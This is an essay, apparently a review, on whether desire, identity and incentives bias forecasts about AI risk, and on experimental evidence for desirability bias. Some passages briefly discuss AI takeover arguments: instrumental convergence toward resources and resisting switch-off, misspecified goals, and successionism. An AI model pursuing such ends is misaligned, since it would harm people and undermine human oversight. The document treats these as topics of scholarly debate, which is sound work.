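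An irrelevant influence on a belief may not count against it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can regard the upbringing that led them to it as good luck. Vavova thinks this is sometimes right, and uses a thought experiment to show when it isn't. You watch a video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data convince you that they do. The experimenters then tell you that half the subjects saw hidden cues in the video that pushed them toward a particular reading of the data. Everyone who saw the cues found the data compelling, and the experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

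You can't reasonably argue that, because pet therapy works and you believe it does, you must have seen the video without the cues. The experimenter could make a similar argument. She might also have been influenced without knowing it, but she has no particular reason to think so, while you have learned that there was a 50% chance you saw the cues. Your conviction may even make it more likely that you did. If everyone who saw the cues was convinced, but only half of those who didn't see them were, then two thirds of the convinced subjects saw the cues. Suppose you should be 90% confident if you read the data properly and 40% confident if the cues misled you. You should then be about 57% confident that pet therapy works.

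This is a counterexample to a strict reading of Lewis's rule. Nobody has shown that pet therapy doesn't work, yet you should be less sure that it does. Bulver's mother had nothing like the experimenters' evidence, since she had no reason to think that men tend to get triangles wrong.

Vavova draws a general principle from the case: if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should revise your confidence to match, as far as you can. "Mistaken" here includes being biased, unreliable or overconfident, as well as believing something false. "Independent" means the reason can't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it, because otherwise anyone could defend a belief by appealing to the belief itself.

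By this test, Cohen should have become less confident. Before he had any view on the distinction, he thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter, one of the schools was leading its students to the wrong view, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. But if Quine had been highly charismatic and Oxford's A. J. Ayer dull, Cohen could have suspected that Harvard students were the ones being swayed by a teacher's charisma. That suspicion doesn't depend on whether Quine was right, so Cohen could then have kept his view.

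The same goes for forecasters. Suppose an AI company randomly assigns new researchers to a safety team or a product team, and after five years most of the safety team expects a catastrophe while most of the product team doesn't. Researchers on either team who thought both teams equally well placed to judge should become less confident in their forecasts. But if only the product team receives a bonus tied to sales, a safety researcher has some independent reason to think the product team's forecasts are further off.

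Vavova rejects a stricter principle that would require people to revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Hardly any belief would meet that standard, because we can't prove that our minds are reliable without using them. So a community doesn't have to prove that it is free of bias before it may hold an unusual forecast, and the critic has to show that an error is likely.

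### Is this just disagreement?

According to Vavova, White thinks that learning where a belief came from is not in itself a reason to doubt it. On his view, Cohen should worry because intelligent people at Harvard disagreed with him, and the story about graduate schools only draws attention to that disagreement. White also considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would side with Quine. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks this worry is also about disagreement.

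Vavova replies that a bias can exist where nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everybody into the same opinion, learning about the brainwashing should still make us doubt that opinion. Something milder could happen in forecasting. If nearly everyone who writes about the distant future prefers an eventful one, they might all agree that the coming decades will be eventful, and their agreement would hide the bias.

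White seems close to right in the ordinary case. If a forecaster knows that equally well-informed people disagree, she may already have become less confident for that reason. If she then learns that differences in taste explain the disagreement, but has no idea whose taste biases their judgment more, she has little reason to revise her forecast further. She has more reason to if she learns that one side is less reliable or that both sides are biased in the same direction, or if she had assumed that her opponents just didn't know the arguments.

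Some philosophers think two people can respond rationally to the same evidence and still reach different conclusions, perhaps because one prefers simple theories and the other prefers theories that explain more. On this view, a forecaster who compares AI to electricity and one who compares it to the arrival of human beings might both be reasonable, and neither would need to worry that a different education would have led them to the other comparison. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards. A forecaster who demands a track record from everyone else's models but not for a favorite scenario makes this mistake, even if rational people can disagree about the same evidence.

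It is often unclear how far to revise a belief, because correcting for an influence requires knowing which way it pushed. People who suspect that they enjoy a scenario too much may overcorrect, and an AI researcher who is afraid of sounding like a crank may already have overcorrected. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning what caused a belief is a reason to worry and to do something about it, but not to give up the belief. For a forecaster, that could mean asking a well-informed opponent to examine the weakest step in the argument.

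### Anyone can find a motive

Critics can find a flattering motive behind almost any forecast. People who work on AI risk may give high estimates because these make their work important. AI developers may give low ones because they would rather be admired for a fantastic technology than feared for a dangerous one. If developers give high estimates instead, a critic can say they are advertising how powerful their products are. Skeptics may give low estimates because these make them look sensible. Such explanations aren't specific to AI, since a critic could attribute the same motive to risk researchers who study nuclear war or climate change. Scott Alexander similarly warned in *Caution on Bias Arguments*, a 2019 blog post, that accusations of bias can be made against nearly everyone.

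An explanation this easy to reverse can't show which forecast is wrong. It leaves the community in the same position as the experimenter in the puppy experiment, who might be under a hidden influence, as anyone might. The critic needs evidence that such an influence is probable, not just possible.

These biases don't necessarily cancel out, though. Everyone has a motive, but some motives may be stronger than others or affect forecasts more. In a lawsuit, for example, both sides want to win, but one may be lying much more than the other.

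To test whether bias affected a forecast, the critic has to say in advance what the bias would lead us to observe, and it has to be something we might not observe. For example, if money makes people at AI companies too optimistic, they should be more optimistic than academics with the same training and information. If the two groups give the same forecasts, that counts against the critic's claim. If the critic then explains that academics are too optimistic as well, because they hope for jobs at the companies, the claim no longer rules anything out.

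A difference between groups doesn't prove bias, because people choose which groups to join. Someone who finds the case for AI risk convincing is more likely to join a community that worries about it, so its members would be unusually worried even if their tastes had no effect on their judgment. Cohen's example is so uncomfortable partly because he chose Oxford for the adventure, long before he had any opinion about analytic truths, whereas few people join an AI-risk group before they have an opinion about AI risk.

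Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same people over time. If owning shares in an AI company makes its employees more optimistic, those who sell should become less optimistic relative to colleagues who keep their shares. A stronger test is to give everyone the same evidence and randomly assign which outcome each person benefits from. If people who benefit from different outcomes still make the same forecasts, wanting an outcome had no detectable effect on what they expected.

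## Which futures each community is said to favor, and why

Anyone running such a test must first say which forecast suits which community. Critics have done this for almost every group in the AI debate. They accuse each group of taste-driven belief, meaning that its members hold a forecast partly because it suits their skills, values or identity, and not only because of the evidence. Even a forecast of disaster can suit people if it makes the next few decades depend on something they are good at, because that makes them important.

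### AI-risk circles and the power of thinking

In the forecasts of AI-risk circles, the most intelligent minds end up controlling the future, and a few people saw this coming because they reasoned carefully. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence* traces the belief to subcultures of the early 2000s that hoped to improve themselves or the world through "hyper-rational thinking". Newport complains that some AI-safety circles now take superintelligence on faith, whereas a biologist who predicted that dinosaurs would soon return would have to explain to skeptical colleagues how that could happen.

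Pinker thinks the fear depends on treating intelligence as a "wish-granting potion". In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, taken from his 2018 book, he identifies two mistakes. The first is confusing intelligence with motivation. He argues that human reasoning comes with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection is competitive, but that engineers could design a machine that is brilliant and entirely selfless. The second is treating intelligence as a single quantity that, in sufficient amounts, will solve any problem. Pinker describes it as a collection of tools for different jobs, each of which needs knowledge that people gain only by testing explanations against the world. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes a more personal remark, that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

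The usual reply is that a dangerous machine wouldn't need to enjoy power. Commenters on the Alignment Forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* point to instrumental convergence, the idea that having more resources and being impossible to switch off would help a machine reach very different goals. The writer Michael Shermer had repeated Pinker's remark, and a response to him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would need emotions to threaten us.

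Pinker does consider a machine that causes disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as making paper clips. He answers that a system clever enough to do this would also understand what its makers meant. But this seems to clash with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation, since a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although OpenAI and DeepMind had both said that was their aim, so he may not have been following the field closely.

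Kevin Kelly, in an essay on his website The Technium, uses the word "thinkism" for overrating intelligence. He describes people who expect a smarter-than-human AI to solve protein folding within hours, order custom-made proteins by courier and have working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly replies that thinking is only part of science. Finding out how cells age takes experiments on living things, which last months or years no matter who designs them. He also notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected this transformation by 2045, had a personal stake in it. Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to see it and then never having to die.

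The protein example now supports both sides. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. Kelly's argument is also mainly about speed. He accepts that smarter-than-human AI is possible and could arrive well before 2045, so when he tells readers they can relax, he assumes that a slower transformation would be safe.

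### Why gloomy forecasts might spread

Sempere, the forecaster who compared the case for AI risk to Christian apologetics, worries about one-sided arguments partly because of who leaves the discussion. The people he lists as likely to leave include neuroscientists who doubt that ever larger neural networks will produce the relevant abilities, engineers who find progress in their field slow, and policy people who expect AI to be safe by default. If pressed for their reasons as they left, they would probably give weak ones, but they might have built a much better case if they had spent years on it.

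Sempere also observes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to see AI as more dangerous. An advocate of that view could say that they learn from the people there who know most about AI. Sempere instead suspects social pressure, because leaders there seem to treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view, and because people cut off from their normal surroundings are more open to odd beliefs, true or false. Both explanations fit the observation. Sempere suggests that a better clue is whether people generally move toward one side as they become better informed.

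Sempere also includes more personal material, such as a comment by a former cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. The cofounder wrote that CFAR "always fetishized the end of the world" and that its way of handling participants was "a great tool for feeling important". Sempere saw similar problems at a rationality camp for young people. But Sempere warns that the whole document is a reaction to one cluster of organizations between 2016 and 2019, and to a worldview that perhaps nobody holds any more.

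The LessWrong writer Valentine also cofounded CFAR and left it, so he may not count as a second source. In the 2025 post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he proposes that gloomy predictions spread in the community partly because they are gloomy. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever, because the situation always looks worse than before and AGI always seems to be just around the corner.

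Valentine's explanation is that many of these people carry distress from before they could speak. On this account, they describe the world as horrifying as a way of crying for comfort. When others agree, they feel heard but not comforted, so they cry louder. In support, Valentine recalls that conversation at rationalist parties in the 2010s often drifted to things like infinite torture. Valentine's parents remember a series of earlier scares, including one that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s. Valentine also confesses, in a short online biography, to having used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

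This is good evidence about Valentine but very weak evidence about anyone else's infancy. Valentine more or less agrees. He writes that he isn't sure anything like this is going on, and that people confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore the idea as a distraction that is hard to disprove. He proposes checking in January 2028. If the world then looks much as it did in 2025, he wants the community to reconsider its focus on doom.

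The replies to the post are more informative than the theory about trauma. One commenter objects that 2028 is the wrong date, because most people they know with fairly short timelines think 2032 to 2037 is most likely. Another answers that the public mostly hears about the most dramatic forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, and the first commenter agrees that coverage leans toward very short timelines. Someone who co-wrote *AI 2027* says he believed its dates when he wrote it. He adds that his timelines have since lengthened by about a year, which he found "really nice, psychologically".

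That last remark counts a little against a craving for doom, at least in one person. The exchange also distinguishes how people make forecasts from how forecasts spread. Even if every forecaster in a community were honest and unbiased, the grimmest forecast could still become the best known. Outsiders would then think the community gloomier than it is, and newcomers who learned about AI from the famous forecasts would start out too gloomy. Another commenter points out that a quiet 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence is further off, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be when it arrives.

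### Values inside the definition of risk

Cremer and Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of the study of existential risk, while working in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three views. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond human biology, total utilitarians seek the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermists give priority to how our actions affect the very distant future. Someone who accepts all three views would consider the loss of a future with an astronomical number of happy digital minds the greatest possible tragedy, and preventing it more important than almost any other work.

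Few people seem to hold this combination of views. Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were male. In a survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The field also depends heavily on very rich donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

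None of this makes the forecasts wrong, and Cremer and Kemp say that being unrepresentative has no bearing on whether the approach is right. They worry that a small, powerful group may choose which risks everyone else has to take. But they also describe how values can directly change an estimate through the definition of what is being estimated. The field commonly defines an existential catastrophe to include any permanent loss of humanity's potential, as well as extinction.

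Suppose two forecasters each give a 4% chance that AI kills everyone and a 6% chance that people live comfortably forever under machines that make all the important decisions. A forecaster who thinks the comfortable future wastes humanity's potential will report a 10% existential risk, while one who would be content with it will report 4%, even though they expect the same things to happen. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists often make a related mistake by reporting the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

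Cremer and Kemp also suspect that desire influences what the field recommends. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but in Cremer and Kemp's reading he favors research on safe AGI over delaying or stopping its development. Researchers in the field are more willing to call for a halt to dangerous work in biology. They may think such a halt is more feasible, but Cremer and Kemp find no convincing argument that it is. They point out that AI, unlike making viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future.

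### Optimists and company leaders

Company leaders have a more obvious motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) divides the AI debate into factions and notes that potential revenue drives some and national security drives others. Investors should pay a great deal for AI now if it will soon do most of the world's scientific work, and so should governments if it will decide wars. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several other works that question the motives and incentives behind claims about AGI.

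The best reply is that these people also know things that others don't. They see new models before the public does, and a company that badly misjudges what AI will be able to do will waste money. So anyone who discounts their forecasts because of the motive has to allow for the knowledge too, and it is hard to say which should count for more.

Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, document that many technology leaders admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The Culture is a civilization without money or compulsory work, in which superintelligent machines called Minds look after everyone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Jeff Bezos named Banks as a great personal favorite, Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for a public reading list, and Elon Musk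 took the name of his family office from one of the novels. The article's introduction connects Sam Altman of OpenAI to the books only by citing commentators who associate his vision with them.

Technology leaders admire Banks's novels even though he was a socialist who detested the super-rich. Boucher and McAvan think the novels give these leaders a ready-made way to describe and justify what they are doing. The people who build the first Minds would be founding a utopia, and could regard any disruption along the way as acceptable. But Boucher and McAvan caution that science fiction should not be seen as "strictly determinative", and the evidence supports that caution. Musk loves the novels and has also called AI "more dangerous than nukes". Plenty of other people have read Banks without expecting such a future, and without a comparison between readers and non-readers we can't tell whether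 the books changed anyone's forecast.

Successionism is the view that it would be good, heroic or inevitable for AI to replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit asks why this view might spread whether or not it is true. In Kulveit's account, AI builders feel a conflict because most of them know the basic arguments that AI could be catastrophic and are speeding it up anyway, yet like nearly everyone they want to see themselves as heroes. They may also be sad that machines will surpass what they are proudest of. Kulveit expects people to keep recombining old ideas until they find a story that relieves this tension, one in which the builder is a hero on the right side of history with a good future ahead.

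Kulveit finds the ingredients in things people have already said. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", which makes a takeover by them sound like an inheritance. In a piece on AI progress, three writers say the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. Kulveit also mentions milder ways to relieve the tension, such as believing the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

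Successionism is mostly a value judgment rather than a forecast. Someone could think it would be good for machines to replace us and also think it will never happen. The claim that AI is inevitable is a forecast, and it is convenient for builders because nobody can blame them much for something that would have happened anyway. The forecast may be true, but the tension Kulveit describes would make builders want to believe it either way.

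Kulveit promises to set aside whether these ideas are true, but he also calls successionism "false and dangerous" and ends with a list of counterarguments. His method applies equally well to his own side's views. If AI builders are endangering everyone, the people warning against them are the heroes, and believing this relieves tensions too. One commenter turned Kulveit's counterarguments into slogans, such as "Humans really do matter", then felt bad about "manufacturing ammunition" for a war of ideas.

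### What skeptics are good at

Skeptics also have skills and loyalties that could influence their forecasts. Pinker, a psychologist, attributes fear of AI to how evolution shaped the primate mind. He made this argument in a book about how much human life has improved, and an approaching catastrophe would have undercut the book's message.

Superforecasters are used to reasoning from base rates, which will serve them well if AI turns out to be one more technology but could mislead them if it resembles nothing before it. In the discussion in Sempere's forecasting group, the forecaster who compared AI risk to apologetics admitted that the same suspicion would apply to new scientific theories that later turn out to be right. He then referred to a "base-rate-y reply", presumably that most new theories turn out to be wrong. Superforecasters can answer that letting taste sway them would have lowered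 their scores on the questions that earned them their reputation, though those questions were mostly short-term. Sempere, himself a forecaster, doubts that anyone can forecast well across decades.

Economists study bottlenecks, the scarce things that limit everything else, so a forecast in which bottlenecks set the pace of change puts their subject at the center. But people in other fields have come to the same view, including Kelly, a writer and editor. Pinker quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster chip but still needs someone to manufacture it, which takes energy, imported materials and specialized equipment. If people with such different expertise reach the same conclusion, professional taste is less likely to explain it, unless they all got it from the same source.

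Social scientists tend to emphasize institutions and relationships. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues argue in *How AI Fails Us* (2021) that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as autonomous when it is really social and relational. Several of them are economists or political theorists, and their definition makes intelligence something their own fields study. Another is Michael Jordan, a leading machine-learning researcher, so professional taste can't fully explain their view either.

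The linguist Emily Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from its first use, in a proposal for a 1956 summer project, and that it still lumps together unrelated technologies such as chess programs, protein models and text generators. She adds that technologists who speak of thinking machines benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction. These claims could all be right and still be weak evidence about the future, because technologies grouped under a misleading name can still change the world.

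Politics may influence which futures people favor as much as profession does. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has convinced itself that AI is "something to hate, to mock, and to ignore". If that is right, many people on the left have never examined the more dramatic forecasts, so their disbelief is weak evidence against those forecasts.

### A forecast about bottlenecks from a bottlenecks lab

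The same test applies to a position between the extremes, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is not like a separate species with a will of its own. They don't mean that it is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks the essay is popular "primarily because people would like it to be true", and admits to wanting it to be true as well.

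Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since announced an organization based on this position, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. In their example from medicine, clinical trials still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so the useful question is how to make testing faster.

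The announcement includes a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the bottlenecks seriously. The chart puts many AI company leaders in the corner for potential only and defenders of the status quo in the corner for bottlenecks only. The new lab is in the corner for both, where its founders think too little work is being done. Almost anyone would choose the lab's corner from that description. For the company leaders' view, the announcement links to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei discusses regulation and people's habits as limits on what AI can achieve.

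Kapoor and colleagues group some of the AI industry's strongest critics with its leaders, because those critics focus on slowing AI's capabilities and pay less attention to what happens afterwards. Cremer and Kemp's complaint also looks dated, since at least some people who fear AI now want to delay it.

The forecast clearly suits its authors. If bottlenecks set the pace, a lab that studies bottlenecks is one of the most useful organizations in the world, just as an alignment lab is if the main danger is a superintelligence with the wrong goals. But people also start labs to study what they already think is important.

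A better defense is that Kapoor and colleagues are running tests that could show they are wrong. They plan frequent evaluations of how well AI agents handle long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with better models. If the agents succeeded, that would count against the team's view that AI is far weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. It wouldn't directly test the claim that organizations set the pace, because AI could become an excellent researcher and hospitals could still take ten years to change. The lab's plans to measure AI's actual benefits, harms and effects on jobs are more relevant to that claim.

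### People who fear what they love

Many of those who love AI most don't expect it to go well, so people don't simply believe what they want to be true. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode, traces the doomer movement's roots to the extropians, who hoped that superintelligence would cure death, and some of whom arranged to have their bodies frozen until it did. Valentine remembers the rationalist community of 2011 as full of excitement about a spacefaring future. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity*, Nathan Labenz calls AI's help with understanding cancer invaluable and hopes for cures for most diseases within a decade, but puts the chance of doom between 10% and 90%. Pinker himself notes that warnings about older dangers, such as overpopulation and pollution, tended to come from romantics and Luddites, while those who warn of newer, high-tech dangers are often scientists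 and technologists.

Warnings of extinction from enthusiasts are a serious problem for a simple wishful-thinking account, because somebody who hopes to live forever has every reason to want the chance of extinction to be low. Such a warning is also better evidence than the same warning from a person who has always disliked computers, since the enthusiast had to overcome a preference to give it. If an enthusiast would warn us with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 5.

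An account based on status or identity can explain the appeal of both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts, because on that account people want to matter. A person who expects AI to save the world and a person who expects it to end the world can both believe that they are living at the most important moment in history and are among the few who understand it. If the appeal of this belief raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of a warning when the danger is real stays at 0.5, the ratio of the second chance to the first falls from 5 to about 1.7, so a warning is still evidence of danger but much weaker evidence.

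A desire to matter could explain both hope and doom about AI, so neither is evidence for that explanation. It has to predict something else. If people want to matter, they should be reluctant to accept that AI's effects will be modest, and more willing to switch between utopia and catastrophe than to settle for anything in between. They should also resist evidence that their own skills won't be needed, even when the news about AI is good. Skeptics who have built a reputation on deflating hype should, by contrast, find it hard to admit that something dramatic is happening.

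Essays and memoirs can reveal motives that an outsider wouldn't have guessed and show how social pressure works in a particular house or workshop, but they can't show how often people behave like this. A confession such as Valentine's carries some extra weight because it is embarrassing, though people who have left a movement also have reasons to portray leaving as wise. Interviews and time spent with a group can show that members reward certain opinions. But none of this evidence shows what the same people would have predicted without the reward. If a community puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, every story in this literature is equally compatible with an unbiased estimate of 29% or 3%.

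## Experiments on whether people forecast what they want

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. They give people a stake in an outcome and then ask for a forecast, mostly using playing cards and small prizes.

### Guesses and probabilities

Krizan and Windschitl's review, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), found 17 reports of experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't influence. Many used a design that Marks introduced in 1951. Children learned what share of a pack were picture cards and then drew a card. A picture card won a point in some packs and lost a point in others. When only one card in ten was a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one.

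Adults also tend to predict the outcomes they want, though less dramatically. Across 12 samples with 841 adults, wanting an outcome multiplied the odds of predicting it by 2.26. If 40% of people predict a card that would lose them money, about 60% would predict the same card if it won them money.

But when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence, the effect disappeared. Across nine samples with 286 people, estimates for wanted and unwanted outcomes differed by an average of 0.01 standard deviations. Psychologists would call a difference of 0.2 small. Half of the results leaned toward pessimism.

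Krizan and Windschitl tentatively suggest that people who know that half the cards are marked can report a probability of 50%. That gives them no reason to guess one outcome over the other, so they may as well guess the one they want. In that case, their desire affects their guess but not their belief. People may also need less evidence to predict something good than to predict something bad.

AI forecasters aren't given the right probability in advance, so contests between people or firms are a better comparison. Krizan and Windschitl could combine only five experiments on such contests, with 409 participants. All five asked for probabilities, and the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, but the results varied widely. In two of the experiments, people joined arbitrary teams for a dart game, and each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other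 team did. In another study, which Krizan and Windschitl couldn't include in the average, people stood to win a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones index moved in a particular way, but this had no detectable effect on their forecasts.

In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues tested whether preferences bias guesses more than probability judgments outside card games too. They led people to prefer one side in a basketball game or an endurance race, showed them most of a close contest, and asked either who would win or who was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent and offered the same two answers, but people favored their preferred side more when asked who would win. Park and colleagues think this is because a prediction seems to leave room for a hunch.

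Professionals also sometimes answer differently when asked for a prediction than when asked for a probability. Park and colleagues cite research on oil exploration in which many experts predicted that a well would succeed while putting its chance of success below 30%. Similarly, hope or dread may influence a person's flat statement that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 more than it would influence the probability they gave.

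### Strong wishes and plenty of feedback

A small prize may not make people want an outcome enough to distort their judgment. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied American football fans, who already cared a great deal. Each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of each game, with small payments for accuracy. The analysis covered the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys.

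The fans' favorite teams won exactly half their games on average, but in every week the fans predicted wins for them at least 60% of the time. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favorite, or 16 points after Massey and colleagues adjusted for the team's strength, the bookmakers' forecast and how familiar the fan was with the team. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

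As the season went on, the fans got better at picking which games their favorite teams would win, though they still expected too many wins. Their predicted margins showed no such improvement. Forecasters can therefore improve without becoming less biased.

The bias was largest in close games. When a favorite team had about a 50% chance of winning, its fans picked it roughly 70% of the time. A small change in belief can produce a large change in picks, since someone who thinks their team has a 51% chance should pick it every time. Massey and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this as a 50% event becoming a 70% probability in the fans' eyes. The fans also predicted margins that were too favorable, which suggests that they weren't only breaking ties in their team's favor. Loyalty might explain some of the bias, since a fan may not want to be on record predicting a loss.

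Massey and colleagues couldn't choose anyone's favorite team. In *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) couldn't choose which candidate voters preferred either, but they could randomly choose the news each voter saw. Before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked 900 people online whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win. Many of Donald Trump's supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win, and some of Clinton's expected Trump to. These mismatches let the researchers separate desirability bias from confirmation bias, which favors evidence for what one already believes. Each person then read a summary of polls that pointed to a win for one of the candidates, and gave a new forecast.

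Among the 811 people in the final analysis, people moved further toward welcome news than toward unwelcome news. The effect was fairly small, accounting for about 4% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the analysis. There was no sign of confirmation bias. People moved more when the polls contradicted their expectations, but mainly because many had started out almost certain and had no room to become more certain. Among the 370 people who started with moderate or low confidence, the median shift on a 100-point scale was about 3 points after welcome news and 0.7 after unwelcome news. Whether the news confirmed their expectations hardly mattered.

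The lack of room to raise an estimate also distorted a comparison between the two camps. Trump's supporters at first looked much more biased than Clinton's, but the difference was no longer significant when Tappin and colleagues left out people who had been nearly certain from the start. A similar mistake would be easy to make with AI forecasts, because a community that already gives its favorite scenario a 98% chance can hardly raise that estimate after good news and so might look unbiased.

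### Panels of experts

Researchers who study the future of technology often use the Delphi method. They ask a panel of experts for anonymous forecasts, show them a summary of the answers and reasons, and let everyone revise their answers in one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but it doesn't correct the bias that comes from a wish the whole panel shares.

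In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analyzed six Delphi studies that asked panelists how probable and how desirable each outcome was. Panelists gave higher probabilities to outcomes they wanted, and lower ones to outcomes they didn't want, than to outcomes they felt neutral about. The gap shrank over the rounds but didn't always close. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer if experts share a strong wish for the same future, and they propose a procedure for estimating, after a study ends, how much desirability affected its results.

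A correction like this estimates what the panel would have forecast if its members had been indifferent to the outcome. Suppose panelists rate an outcome's desirability from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Their average rating is 4.4 and their average probability is 62%. If each extra point of desirability goes with 5 extra percentage points of probability, the estimate for a neutral panel is 62 − (1.4 × 5), or 55%.

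This correction works only if panelists differ in how much they want the outcome. If everyone rates its desirability 5, there is nobody to compare them with, and this is most likely to happen in a close-knit community. The correction can also remove real knowledge. A panelist who has seen a working prototype may both like a technology more and have better reason to expect it, so adjusting that forecast toward those of indifferent panelists would make it less accurate.

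The link may also be stronger for more distant forecasts. *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, another Delphi study, found that experts' ratings of a scenario's desirability and probability had a correlation of 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for the future. This could be because wishes have more influence where there are fewer facts, or because experts believe that people will work to bring about desirable arrangements.

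Specialists have a further reason to be hopeful, because they have invested in their subject. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used Delphi surveys on technology from Germany (1993) and Austria (1998), in which panelists rated their own expertise on each topic. Panelists who rated their expertise higher were more optimistic. Those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government, especially about whether an innovation would be realized and whether their country could lead in exploiting it.

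Tichy attributes the specialists' optimism to their personal involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to implement an innovation and get people to use it. The optimism was strongest for organizational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, which fits this explanation, since the difficulty in reorganizing a company is seldom technical. Economists make a similar point about AI developers. Tichy considers self-rating an acceptable way to choose experts but thinks a panel should mix specialists with people who know the subject less well and work elsewhere.

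A gap between specialists and everyone else doesn't by itself show which group is wrong. Tichy's finding also concerns optimism about whether a technology will succeed and how well. An AI researcher who expects rapid progress followed by catastrophe is optimistic in this sense, despite expecting the technology's consequences to be terrible.

### Small biases at every stage

People can also reach the conclusion they want by being selective about arguments. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd (2026) argues that this makes almost everyone in the AI debate overconfident. Seth Herd studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research program before moving to AI alignment in 2022. Herd suggests that people on any side may want a bright future to look forward to, feel loyal to a theory or a group, or want to see themselves as willing to face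 doom.

Most of the evidence comes from politics. Herd estimates from a meta-analysis of political bias that people typically rate arguments for their own side 8% to 16% better than opposing ones. According to Herd, Taber and Lodge (2006) found gaps of 30% to 40% among more knowledgeable students with strong views, even though they had told the students to be objective. These students spent longer on opposing arguments, mostly finding fault with them. Herd also cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, which gave an odds ratio of 1.92 for choosing agreeable over disagreeable material. Herd takes this to mean that people choose almost two articles supporting their side for every one opposing it.

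Much of this could happen without any wishing, because someone with good reasons for a view should be suspicious of an argument against it. Herd cites a 2025 proof by Little that when researchers know people's political loyalties but not their prior beliefs, an unbiased reasoner with different prior beliefs could have given the same answers as a biased one. Melnikoff and Strohminger argue that even wishful updating can follow Bayes' rule, if feelings count as information. Borghi and Shankar discuss that work in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*.

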